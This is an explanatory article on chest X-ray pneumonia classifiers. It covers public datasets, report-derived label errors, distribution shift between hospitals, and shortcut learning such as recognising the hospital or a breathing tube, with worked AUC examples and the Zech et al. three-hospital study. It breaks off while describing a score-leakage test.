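# Predicting pneumonia from chest X-rays at new hospitals, and testing whether the model relies on the lungs

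## Pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and how a classifier can be right for the wrong reason

Pneumonia is an infection that fills parts of the lung with fluid and inflammatory cells. Doctors usually look for it with a chest X-ray, because X-rays are quick, cheap and available in almost every hospital. A pneumonia classifier is a program that takes an X-ray image and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that pneumonia is more likely. Research on these programs grew quickly after *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) described a public collection of 108,948 labelled X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

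Classifiers often do well on new patients from the hospital that supplied the training X-rays and worse on patients from other hospitals. This is partly because an X-ray carries traces of the machine, the ward and the hospital as well as showing the lungs. When those traces correlate with pneumonia, a classifier can score well by using them.

### What the film shows, and what it leaves open

In a frontal chest X-ray, rays pass through the chest to a detector, and tissue that absorbs more of them appears paler. Air absorbs very little, so healthy lungs appear as two dark areas on either side of the white heart and spine, with the ribs crossing them. The image also includes the shoulders, the base of the neck, the top of the abdomen and some empty background, where there is often printed text.

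In pneumonia, fluid replaces the air in the lung's small air sacs, and the affected part looks pale on an X-ray. Radiologists call any area that is paler than it should be an opacity, or consolidation when fluid or other material has filled the air spaces. Older reports often use the word infiltrate. The change may be one dense patch or a faint haze across both lungs.

Many other conditions produce the same paleness or the same symptoms. According to *Rational Use of CT-Scan for the Diagnosis of Pneumonia*, heart failure, flare-ups of chronic lung disease and cancer make pneumonia harder to diagnose in elderly patients. *Diagnostic accuracy of C-reactive protein and procalcitonin in suspected community-acquired pneumonia* explains that doctors over-diagnose pneumonia when a patient with a cough has an opacity from some other cause, and miss it when the opacity is very faint or lies behind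 another structure. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates findings, which are visible on the film, from diagnoses, and counts pneumonia as a diagnosis because it also depends on laboratory tests, the physical examination, and the symptoms and their timing. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) likewise calls pneumonia a clinical diagnosis, and uses the label for films that suggested infection.

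Chest X-rays miss many of the opacities found by computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections from many X-ray exposures. *Concordance of chest x-ray with chest CT by body mass index* cites a study of 3,423 emergency patients who had both. The X-ray showed an opacity in only 44% of the patients in whom CT found one, and it was clear in 93% of the patients without one. According to the same article, doctors still start with the X-ray because its radiation dose is about 0.1 millisievert, compared with 6.1 for CT. Readers also disagree about what an X-ray shows. *Diagnostic performance of chest X-ray for the diagnosis of community acquired pneumonia* reports that, in a small group of acutely ill patients, the treating physician and the radiologist agreed on 71.4% of X-rays.

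*Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia* (Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues, 2024) compares doctors and a classifier on the same 430 patients in Geneva and Paris. Expert panels had diagnosed the patients retrospectively, using all the scans, laboratory results and clinical notes. From the chest X-ray alone, senior radiologists were right in 71% to 76% of patients, the classifier in 71% to 73%, and emergency physicians in 63% to 64%. Radiologists reading CT scans were right in 79% of one group and 90% of the other, but the panels had also seen those scans, which inflates these figures. A classifier that seems to do far better than this from the X-ray alone deserves some suspicion.

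### Views, portable machines, markers and tubes

Radiographers take frontal films in two ways. For a back-to-front film (posterior-anterior, or PA), the patient normally stands with the chest against the detector, and the rays enter through the back. For a front-to-back film (anterior-posterior, or AP), the rays enter through the chest, which suits a patient who is lying or propped up in bed. The heart sits towards the front of the body, so on an AP film it is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Bustos and colleagues warn that a model trained on few AP films may report an enlarged heart when only the view has changed. Posture also affects how fluid around the lung appears. It settles into a curved edge at the bottom when the patient stands and spreads into a haze when the patient lies down.

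The view is a clue to how ill a patient is. Staff use a portable machine at the bedside when patients are too unstable to travel to the radiology department, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report for their own data in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Portable films are AP films, so patients with AP films are usually sicker than those with PA films, who are usually well enough to stand. Some machines print labels such as "PORTABLE" and "SEMI-UPRIGHT" on the image, as Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) note in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, found films marked "MICU", for medical intensive care unit.

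Side markers are metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray field to show left or right. They have no medical connection with pneumonia, but they can correlate with it because hospitals differ in the shape and position of their markers and in how sick their patients are.

Support devices are the tubes, lines, wires and pacemakers that show up white on the film. They appear in 56.4% of the studies that Irvin and colleagues collected at Stanford (a study is one examination, which may include several films). In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out that breathing tubes and chest drains are indirect signs of severe illness, and that pacemakers can be a proxy for chronic heart disease.

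### How developers train and score a classifier

Developers start with films labeled 1 for pneumonia or 0 for no pneumonia, and divide the patients into groups. Zech and colleagues used 70% of patients for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and kept all of a patient's films in the same group. They shrank each film to 224 by 224 pixels and passed it through a neural network with almost seven million adjustable numbers, called weights. Earlier training on everyday photographs had set these weights to useful values.

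For each film the network returns a score p. The training program compares p with the label y by means of a loss, usually this one:

loss = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

With natural logarithms, the loss for a film of a patient with pneumonia is 0.11 if the score is 0.9 and 1.20 if the score is 0.3. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over a small batch of films, then repeats this with the next batch, going through the whole collection several times. It stops when the loss on the tuning patients no longer falls. Many papers call this ordinary training empirical risk minimisation.

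The formula uses only the score and the label, not where on the film the evidence was. If a pale patch of lung and a metal letter in the corner predict the label equally well, nothing in ordinary training favors the patch.

Ten invented test films illustrate the usual measures. Four are from patients with pneumonia, and the model gives them scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The other six are from patients without pneumonia, and they get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

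- Prevalence is the share of films labelled positive, here 4 in 10, or 40%.
- The threshold is the score above which the model reports pneumonia. At a threshold of 0.5 it reports four films, three of them correctly.
- Sensitivity is the share of the sick whom the model reports: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of the others whom it leaves alone: 5 of 6, or 83%.
- AUC is the chance that a random positive film scores above a random negative one. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the positive film wins 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
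- Calibration is the match between scores and observed frequencies. The four films above the threshold have an average score of 0.75, and three of the four patients have pneumonia, so calibration there is exact.

Halving all ten scores leaves the films in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.875. But no score now reaches 0.5, so the model flags no patients and sensitivity falls to zero. In the group of films whose scores now average 0.375, 75% of the patients are ill. A published AUC therefore does not show that a threshold will work or that the scores can be read as probabilities of illness.

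An internal test uses unseen patients from the training hospitals, and an external test uses patients from other hospitals. Hofmeister and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.985 on the internal test, scored against labels from routine radiology reports, and about 0.74 on the external test in Geneva and Paris, scored against the expert panels' diagnoses. Both the hospitals and the source of the diagnosis changed, so the drop has no single cause. But the senior radiologists reached only 0.72 to 0.78 on the same external X-rays, which suggests that much of the drop comes from the limits of what a chest X-ray can show.

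### The public datasets

Most research in this field draws on a few public collections. ChestX-ray14 is the enlarged version of the NIH collection. Irvin and colleagues assembled CheXpert at Stanford Hospital, and Johnson and colleagues prepared the labelled version of MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a hospital in Boston. PadChest comes from one hospital in Alicante. Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) gathered the films in *VinDr-CXR* from two hospitals in Hanoi, and *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* describes the children's set from Guangzhou. The MIMIC-CXR patient count below comes from *CheXmask* (2023), a set of computer-drawn lung outlines for several of these collections.

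| Dataset | Country | Images | Patients | Source of labels | Labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | USA | 112,120 | 30,805 | Software, from radiology reports | 1.2% |
| CheXpert | USA | 224,316 | 65,240, in hospital and outpatient | Software, from radiology reports | 2.4%, and 8.3% "uncertain" |
| MIMIC-CXR | USA | 377,110 | 65,379, from the emergency department | Software, from radiology reports | 6.9%, and 7.8% "uncertain" |
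| PadChest | Spain | 160,868 | 67,625, of all ages | Physicians for 27% of reports in the original labelling effort, software for the rest | 5.4% |
| VinDr-CXR | Vietnam | 18,000 | Adults, PA films only | Radiologists, from the images | 3.1% in the training set, 8.2% in the test set |
| Guangzhou children's set | China | 5,856 | Children aged 1 to 5 | Two doctors, with a third checking the test set | 73% |

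The percentages count images in some collections and studies in others, so small differences between them mean little. How the images were labeled matters more. In the four largest collections, people or software took the labels from radiologists' reports without looking at the films, and software misreads some reports. Radiologists in Hanoi labeled the films directly, with three reading each training image and five reading each test image, but they had no clinical information about the patients. It is unclear whether the doctors who labeled the Guangzhou films used clinical criteria.

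### Shifts, shortcuts and nuisances

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Moving a model to a new hospital usually introduces several such differences at once, and it helps to distinguish them because they harm its predictions in different ways.

Under an acquisition shift, the same patient would produce a different image because the scanner, exposure, contrast processing, file compression or printed text has changed. For example, Johnson and colleagues blacked out names and dates on the Boston films but kept radiologically useful text, whereas Nguyen and colleagues removed all text from the Hanoi films. A model that relies on printed text in the Boston films therefore can't do so in the Hanoi films.

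A change in patient mix means the X-rays come from different kinds of patients. For example, emergency patients in Boston and toddlers in Guangzhou differ in body size, other illnesses and the kinds of pneumonia they get.

Pure prevalence shift changes only the proportion of sick to healthy patients, while the films within each group look the same as before. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same, because sensitivity depends only on the sick patients, specificity only on the healthy ones, and AUC on pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. But the model's predicted probabilities are no longer calibrated, and the chance that an alert is correct changes. At a clinic where 40 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, the model from the ten-film example would flag 30 of the 40, along with 160 of the 960 who don't have it. Fewer than one alert in six would be correct, compared with three in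 four in the original example.

Labelling shift is a change in the rule for calling a film positive. For example, counting the "uncertain" studies in CheXpert as pneumonia raises its prevalence from 2.4% to 10.8% without changing the images. A model can then appear to get better or worse even though it gives every image the same score as before.

A nuisance is a variable, such as the hospital or the view, whose relation to the label can change between datasets. AP films usually come from sicker patients, so pneumonia is usually more common on AP films than on PA films. But in the CheXpert training films, which come from Stanford, Janizek and colleagues found pneumonia labels on 2.1% of AP films and 3.9% of PA films. A model that scores PA films slightly higher for pneumonia will therefore do better at Stanford but worse at a hospital where the usual pattern holds.

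A nuisance is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. It becomes a shortcut if the model uses it to predict. Every collection of films has nuisances, and developers have to run experiments to find out whether their model uses any of them as shortcuts. Zech and colleagues found shortcuts in pneumonia classifiers when they compared three hospital systems, and other researchers later found them in COVID-19 detectors.

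### Use of the lungs, and survival of a change of hospital

People who worry about shortcuts tend to ask whether the model "looks at the lungs". They may be asking whether it uses the lung pixels to make its decision or whether it stays accurate at a new hospital, and either can be true without the other.

Suppose two hospitals supply the training films. Northside treats very sick patients, and 30% of its films show pneumonia, compared with 3% at Southside. Northside's scanner software sharpens every picture, which leaves a fine grain over the whole film, including the lungs. Because grainy films show pneumonia more often, the model's score comes to depend mostly on the grain between the ribs. When someone blacks out everything except the lungs, the scores barely change. The test correctly shows that the model relies on the lung area, but the model is mostly using the grain there rather than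 signs of pneumonia. When an outpatient clinic with the same scanner software installs the model, it reports pneumonia in many healthy patients because their films have the same grain.

The case is invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of a film were each enough on their own to identify the hospital, so cropping out the corners would not have helped the clinic.

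Now suppose that a model's score depends mainly on whether the X-ray shows a ventilated patient's breathing tube, a thin line in the windpipe above the lungs. Patients on ventilators get pneumonia more often than other patients at every hospital, so the AUC stays high at each new hospital that has an intensive care unit. Blacking out the lungs has little effect on the score. The model has passed its external tests, but it is of no use to a man who walks into the emergency department with a cough and a small early patch in one lung, because he has no tube. Zech and colleagues warned that a model that exploits common medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical value.

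Evidence from outside the lungs can be legitimate, though. Pneumonia often causes fluid to collect around the lung, and some of that fluid can fall outside a lung outline drawn by software. A model that uses this fluid is relying on a real effect of the disease, but a strict test of reliance on lung pixels would count that against it.

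## Choosing the labels and measuring performance at an unseen hospital

An AUC depends on the model, the X-rays and the labels. Developers who want to know whether a pneumonia model will work at a new hospital therefore have to decide what counts as pneumonia and which hospitals to keep out of training. A bad choice on either point can make the model look better or worse than it is.

### How software turns reports into labels

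Radiologists describe films in free text, usually with a Findings section that describes what is on the film and an Impression that interprets it. As *VisualCheXbert* (2021) explains, the software behind the CheXpert labels uses the Impression to mark each condition as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. Pneumonia is marked negative if the Impression rules it out, and blank if the Impression doesn't mention it. The NIH labels came from another program, which parsed sentences into grammatical trees and applied handwritten rules. For films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand, fitted a statistical model to the words and word pairs in them, and used that model to label the rest.

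Negated phrases often cause labelling errors. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a Boston report on a patient with lymphoma and a fever. The radiologist was asked to look for pneumonia and found no consolidation to suggest it, but the software labelled the film positive for pneumonia.

Blank labels are also a problem. *CheXNet* (2017), an early pneumonia model trained on NIH films, counted every film without a pneumonia label as negative. But the NIH collection has 4,667 films labelled with consolidation and only 1,353 labelled with pneumonia. So at least 3,314 films with consolidation count as negative, although many may look just like the positive ones.

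### What radiologists found when they checked the labels

*Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) reports an expert re-reading of films from ChestX-ray14. Of the films labelled as pneumonia, 60% were labelled correctly under a permissive rule and 50% under a stricter, clinical one. The dataset's creators had reported a corresponding figure of 66% for their text mining. The re-reading could not show how many cases of pneumonia the labels had missed.

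Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 20 films labeled as pneumonia from each of two other collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The radiologists agreed with the label on 9 and 8 of the MIMIC-CXR films, and on 7 and 3 of the CheXpert films. The samples are small, but the radiologists also agreed with the pneumonia label less often than with other labels. For an enlarged heart in MIMIC-CXR, they agreed on 16 and 19 of 20 films.

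The software causes much of the error in the labels. Across all six categories in the CheXpert check, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 of 120 films, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of those. However, the two radiologists disagreed on about one film in five, so better software would not remove all the doubt.

Errors on this scale limit the AUC that even a perfect model can reach. Suppose half of the positive labels are wrong, all the negative labels are right, and the mislabelled films look like any other negative film. A perfect model ranks the truly positive half above every negative film and ranks the mislabelled half no better than chance. Its measured AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If 60% of the positive labels are right, it is 0.80.

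CheXNet had an AUC of 0.768 for pneumonia on the NIH labels. Label errors limit the AUC only loosely, because some of the wrongly labelled films probably show another lung disease, and a model may give those films high scores too. Still, an AUC of 0.95 against such labels would be a reason to look for shortcuts.

### Labels from the image and labels from the report

Even careful people get different labels from a film and from its report. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labelled 650 films from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and the 650 reports without seeing the films. A senior radiologist settled the two radiologists' disagreements about the films.

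They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers each call 10% of films positive at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so readers who agree on 90% have a kappa of only 0.44. Fytas and colleagues mostly used a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between positive and negative counts more than one between positive and uncertain.

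For consolidation, the common finding closest to pneumonia, the two radiologists had a kappa of 0.94 when they labelled reports and 0.47 when they labelled films. Kappa between the settled film labels and the report labels was only about 0.22. So report labels can be highly reproducible and still differ from what radiologists see on the film.

The choice between film labels and report labels changed the models' measured performance. Fytas and colleagues tested 21 models, some of them in several versions. The average AUC for consolidation was 0.77 against the film labels and 0.71 against the report labels. The model that ranked first on the film labels ranked 13th on the report labels.

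Pneumonia was too rare for this analysis, but the label counts show how uncertain its label is. The Boston films in the table are a subset of MIMIC-CXR.

| Films | Basis of the label | Pneumonia positive | Pneumonia uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 650 | Film only, one radiologist | 0 | 0 |
| Cambridge, 650 | Film only, the other radiologist | 10 | 65 |
| Cambridge, 650 | Report only, one radiologist | 1 | 1 |
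| Cambridge, 650 | Report only, the other radiologist | 11 | 8 |
| Boston, 735 | Film only, one radiologist | 5 | 84 |
| Boston, 735 | Film only, the other radiologist | 0 | 33 |
| Boston, 735 | Findings section of the report | 36 | 48 |
| Boston, 735 | Impression section of the report | 54 | 81 |

The likely reason is that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis. A radiologist who knows the patient has a fever and a cough can write "pneumonia" in the Impression, but one who has only the film can say little more than that part of the lung is too pale. Even with the patient's history, the Boston radiologists hedged more often than they gave a definite answer.

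Fytas and colleagues do not recommend one source of labels for every purpose. If a developer claims that a model finds visible opacities, several radiologists should label the test films from the images alone. If the developer claims that it finds patients with pneumonia, the test needs a clinical diagnosis, such as those the expert panels made for the patients in Geneva and Paris. Rafferty and Rajan accept automatic labels for training, where scale matters, but not as a clinical reference standard.

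Whatever the source of the labels, developers should publish the labelling rule: which software and version they used, which part of the report it processed, and how they handled uncertain and blank labels.

### Splitting the films and reporting the results

The NIH collection averages between three and four films per patient. Two films of the same person show the same ribs, any pacemaker and often the same illness. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can do well by recognising the patient. All of a patient's films therefore have to go into the same set.

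An external test also requires holding out whole hospitals. No film from a held-out hospital may influence the training, the choice of settings, when training stops, or the threshold. If developers adjust the model after seeing its results at that hospital and then test it there again, they have used the hospital's films as tuning data. With four hospitals, they can train on three and test on the fourth, then repeat until each has been the test hospital once.

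Datasets with different names can come from the same hospital. The Radiological Society of North America's pneumonia dataset, for example, consists of NIH films with new labels, so it is not an external test for a model trained on ChestX-ray14, which also comes from the NIH.

Labels should mean the same thing at every hospital. Rafferty and Rajan matched six categories across four datasets with a radiologist's advice, and left out vague ones such as "infiltration".

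The results then need one row per hospital, with the number of films, the number of positives, the prevalence, the share of portable films, and the AUC with its confidence interval, which shows how much the AUC might change with a different sample of patients. Splitting the rows by age and sex also helps. For one model trained and tested on CheXpert, Rafferty and Rajan found an AUC, averaged over six findings, of 0.883 for patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.597 for those under 40.

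A high external score does not prove that a model transfers well. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition for chest X-ray models, every entry did better on the external films from NIH than on the internal ones from Spain. The organisers caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the NIH set was small and selected, and the two sets differed in prevalence, view and resolution. They measured performance by average precision, which summarises the share of alerts that are correct across all thresholds. Average precision tends to rise with prevalence even when the model has not improved.

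AUC does not have this problem within one hospital, but it does when developers pool X-rays from hospitals with different pneumonia prevalence and calculate a single AUC, as the first large study of pneumonia models across hospitals showed.

### The three-hospital study by Zech and colleagues

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 frontal films from three hospital systems: 112,120 from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a network at Indiana University. The prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. They trained the same kind of network on NIH films, on Mount Sinai films and on both, and kept Indiana as an external test. These are the AUCs:

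| Training films | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai in one test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.733 on the NIH films alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone. The single-hospital models had scored about the same on their own films. At Indiana, the jointly trained model's AUC was 0.815, significantly below 0.931.

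The combined figure is so high because most of its pairs set a sick patient at Mount Sinai against a healthy patient at NIH, and a model can win such a pair by recognising the hospital. To see how much this is worth, take a rule that ignores the film and gives every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one. Its AUC follows from the counts:

- Mount Sinai has 14,515 positive and 27,881 negative films. NIH has 1,353 positive and 110,767 negative films.
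- A random positive film comes from Mount Sinai with probability 14,515 / 15,868 = 0.915.
- A random negative film comes from NIH with probability 110,767 / 138,648 = 0.799.
- The rule wins the pair when both of these happen: 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731.
- When both films come from the same hospital, the scores are tied, and a tie counts as half a win. This happens in 0.252 of pairs and adds 0.126.
- The AUC is 0.731 + 0.126 = 0.857.

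Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they calculated the figure on their test films alone, which had a slightly different mix. A program that uses no information from the lungs would therefore score higher than every single-hospital result in the table.

This does not prove that the network used the hospital in the same way, so they ran an experiment with five cohorts of 20,000 patients. Each cohort had half its patients from each hospital and an overall prevalence of 5%. The cohorts differed only in how the sick patients were divided between the hospitals. In the table, the column for the hospital-only rule comes from the same calculation as above.

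| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Hospital-only rule, AUC | Network, internal AUC | Network, Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal and Indiana AUCs were almost the same when the prevalence was equal, but the internal AUC was higher and the Indiana AUC lower when it was unequal. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers had changed little else.

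The evidence that the shortcut also reduced performance at Indiana is weaker. Indiana had only 39 positive films, and the 95% confidence intervals for the AUC there overlap. The interval was 0.645 to 0.819 for the model trained on the balanced cohort and 0.552 to 0.730 for the model trained on the most unequal cohort. The published significance tests compare internal with external AUCs and do not compare the Indiana results with each other. With so few positive films, the lack of a significant drop at Indiana for the single-hospital models does not show that they transferred well.

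With so few positives, the interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Halving it would take about four times as many positives, or 156, which at Indiana's prevalence means about 15,000 films. Developers should do this calculation before they choose a test hospital.

The study has other limits:

- The labelling rules differed. At Mount Sinai a film counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which is more liberal than the rules at NIH and Indiana. Some of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% is therefore labelling shift.
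- The patients differed as well. Most Mount Sinai films were portable films of inpatients, whereas all the Indiana films came from outpatients.
- The researchers had no details about the patients that would separate these causes, and they had not fixed their analysis plan in advance.

The combined AUC of 0.931 still doesn't show how well the model would perform at a new hospital. A model that relies on a difference in labelling rules between two hospitals is no more useful at a third than one that relies on a difference in patients.

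### How easily a network recognises the hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system each film came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana films (95.6%).

The same problem can arise between departments when a model is used in a single hospital. For all 6,254 portable test films from Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether the film came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency films with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. They noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

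To find which parts of a film revealed the hospital, researchers divided each of 100 NIH films into a 7 by 7 grid. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and every film had at least 21 such regions. The side markers in the corners were especially strong clues. The regions are not fully independent, because the grid comes from the network's last layer, where each cell also contains information from the surrounding image.

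Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed that doubt in *When More is Less* by training networks to identify whether an X-ray came from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH or PadChest using only a square at its center. Accuracy was 99.4% with a square of 128 by 128 pixels and 73% with one of 8 by 8 pixels, about a thousandth of a standard input image. Guessing would give 25%. Cropping to the central region therefore leaves plenty of information about which hospital an X-ray came from.

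They also found that a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the internal summaries of networks they had trained only to detect disease. It did so with almost perfect accuracy for every network, even for hospitals that had supplied no training films. This shows that the networks have information about the hospital, but not whether they use it in their decisions.

### Seven architectures on four datasets

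Better network designs have not solved the problem. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven common architectures on each of four public datasets and tested each model on all four. They used only PA films, so differences in X-ray view cannot explain the results. The table gives the AUCs for one architecture, DenseNet-161, averaged over six categories: pneumonia, collapsed lung, enlarged heart, lung cancer, fluid around the lung, and no finding.

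| Training dataset | MIMIC-CXR test | CheXpert test | ChestX-ray14 test | PadChest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| CheXpert | 0.561 | 0.848 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.652 | 0.516 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.578 | 0.646 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

All the internal results are far above the external ones, and several external results are no better than guessing. No architecture was reliably robust. According to Rafferty and Rajan, the drop in performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the network's design. Thresholds chosen on one dataset also often failed on another.

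The drop is clear, but its size is uncertain. For pneumonia alone, the single-hospital models of Zech and colleagues had external AUCs of about 0.70 to 0.76, and fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart should be easier to see than pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan also ran each combination only once, and similar networks gave very different results. Of the models trained on MIMIC-CXR, ResNet101 reached 0.860 on PadChest, while the closely related ResNeXt101 reached 0.485. This gap suggests that chance in training or image preparation affected the results. The exact figures may therefore not be repeatable, and they are weak evidence about pneumonia in particular.

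Rafferty and Rajan's network for identifying a film's source dataset was correct for 100% of MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 films, 99.9% of PadChest films and 89.7% of CheXpert films. Seven years after Zech and colleagues' work, the hospital is still as easy to recognise in the collections that most developers use.

### When films from a second hospital help

Compton and colleagues used the four datasets above, with nine labels, to test whether training on more hospitals helps a model that fails elsewhere. They trained a network on one hospital's X-rays, then on X-rays from that hospital and a second one, and tested both versions on new patients from the two hospitals. This test favors adding the second hospital's X-rays, because half of the evaluation uses patients from that hospital.

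They divided the test films into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four. Adding data from the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%).

The explanation is again prevalence. When it differs between the two hospitals, a model that uses the hospital as a shortcut will miss sick patients at the hospital with lower prevalence and raise false alarms at the other. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom such a shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others. Some losses may instead occur because a network trained on a lower share of positives gives lower scores in general, so at a fixed threshold it misses more sick patients even without using the shortcut.

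Pneumonia was among the labels most harmed by the extra films, with few improvements and many large losses. Models for an enlarged heart, which is easier to recognise, almost always improved. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies more on the hospital when the disease is hard to see. The pneumonia models were also poor to begin with, and the median accuracy in their worst group was only 16%.

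A developer can equalise pneumonia prevalence across hospitals by discarding healthy films from the hospital with the lower prevalence. In the study's data, prevalence was 6.82% in MIMIC-CXR and 1.31% in the NIH set, so matching the two means discarding about 91,000 of 113,000 NIH films. Balancing beat simple pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt performance, but it beat training on one hospital in only 33. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, probably because of the lost films. Other methods are designed to remove the hospital signal during training without discarding data.

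These results are compatible with those of Zech and colleagues, whose model trained on two hospitals had the highest AUC at Indiana. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients within one hospital, while worst-group accuracy depends on the chosen threshold and on the patients the model serves worst, so AUC can rise while worst-group accuracy falls. Indiana was also a third hospital, not one of the two used for training, and its 39 positive cases are too few to show which training set was best for it.

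Adding training films from a second hospital is most likely to help when the first hospital has few positive films and the second has many, or when their prevalences are similar. Developers can check this by training the model with and without the second hospital's films and comparing sensitivity and specificity at each hospital separately.

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) later supported the warning. It describes a trade-off between the size of the training set and its distance from the target hospital's data. In the simplest version of its model, the distance of a mixture is the weighted average of the distances of its parts. If a hospital has 1,000 cases of its own at a distance of 0.1 and adds 9,000 from elsewhere at a distance of 0.5, the mixture's distance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46. The training set is then ten times larger but much less like the hospital's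 patients, and whether the added data helps depends on the case. The paper proposes using a small sample from each candidate hospital to estimate its distance, then adding data from the closest ones first. It studied intensive-care records, so it is uncertain how well the method carries over to X-rays.

*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports the same pattern in breast X-rays. Adding outside collections with a high share of abnormal images lowered the AUC on a screening population in every configuration, and the loss grew with each added source. Here the added data had more disease than the target, so high prevalence in the second hospital does not guarantee a gain.

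It is safer to add training films from the hospital where the model will be used. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), on a chest X-ray system for Thailand, cites earlier work by the same team in which adapting a model to local films closed much of the performance gap for Thai patients. But a hospital that supplied training films can no longer serve as the external test, so the developers then need another hospital for that.

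## Finding which non-medical features the classifier uses

A network can recognise which hospital a film came from without using that information to detect pneumonia, so developers have to test the classifier itself. They can try to predict the suspected feature from the pneumonia score, compare films with and without the feature, edit films and check whether the score changes, or examine the network's internal layers.

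### Features a network can read and features it uses

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. Their networks could predict a patient's age, sex and body mass index from a single film, with AUCs of at least 0.90. They then trained a network to diagnose heart failure on a sample in which heart failure was correlated with being 63 or older. On test patients without that correlation, its AUC was only 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77). A different training method reached 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92) from the same skewed sample, so the films contained enough information for a better result. A network can predict age from almost any set of chest X-rays, but using age helps it only where age is correlated with the diagnosis.

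Janizek and colleagues got similar results with the CheXpert films. A network trained to tell AP from PA films had an AUC of 1.0, and one trained to identify the patient's sex had an AUC of 0.9997. Even in a network trained only on everyday photographs, the internal representations of AP and PA films were separate.

A high AUC for detecting a feature in the X-rays shows only that the pneumonia classifier might be using it. A low AUC is more useful, because if a network of the same design can't detect the feature after training on plenty of films, the pneumonia classifier probably can't use it either.

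### Predicting the view from the pneumonia score

The score-leakage test asks whether the pneumonia score by itself gives the nuisance away:

1. Run the finished classifier on a set of films and keep only its pneumonia score for each.
2. Train a second, much smaller model to guess the nuisance, such as the view, from that one number.
3. Measure the second model's AUC on other patients. An AUC of 0.5 means that it found no trace of the nuisance in the score.

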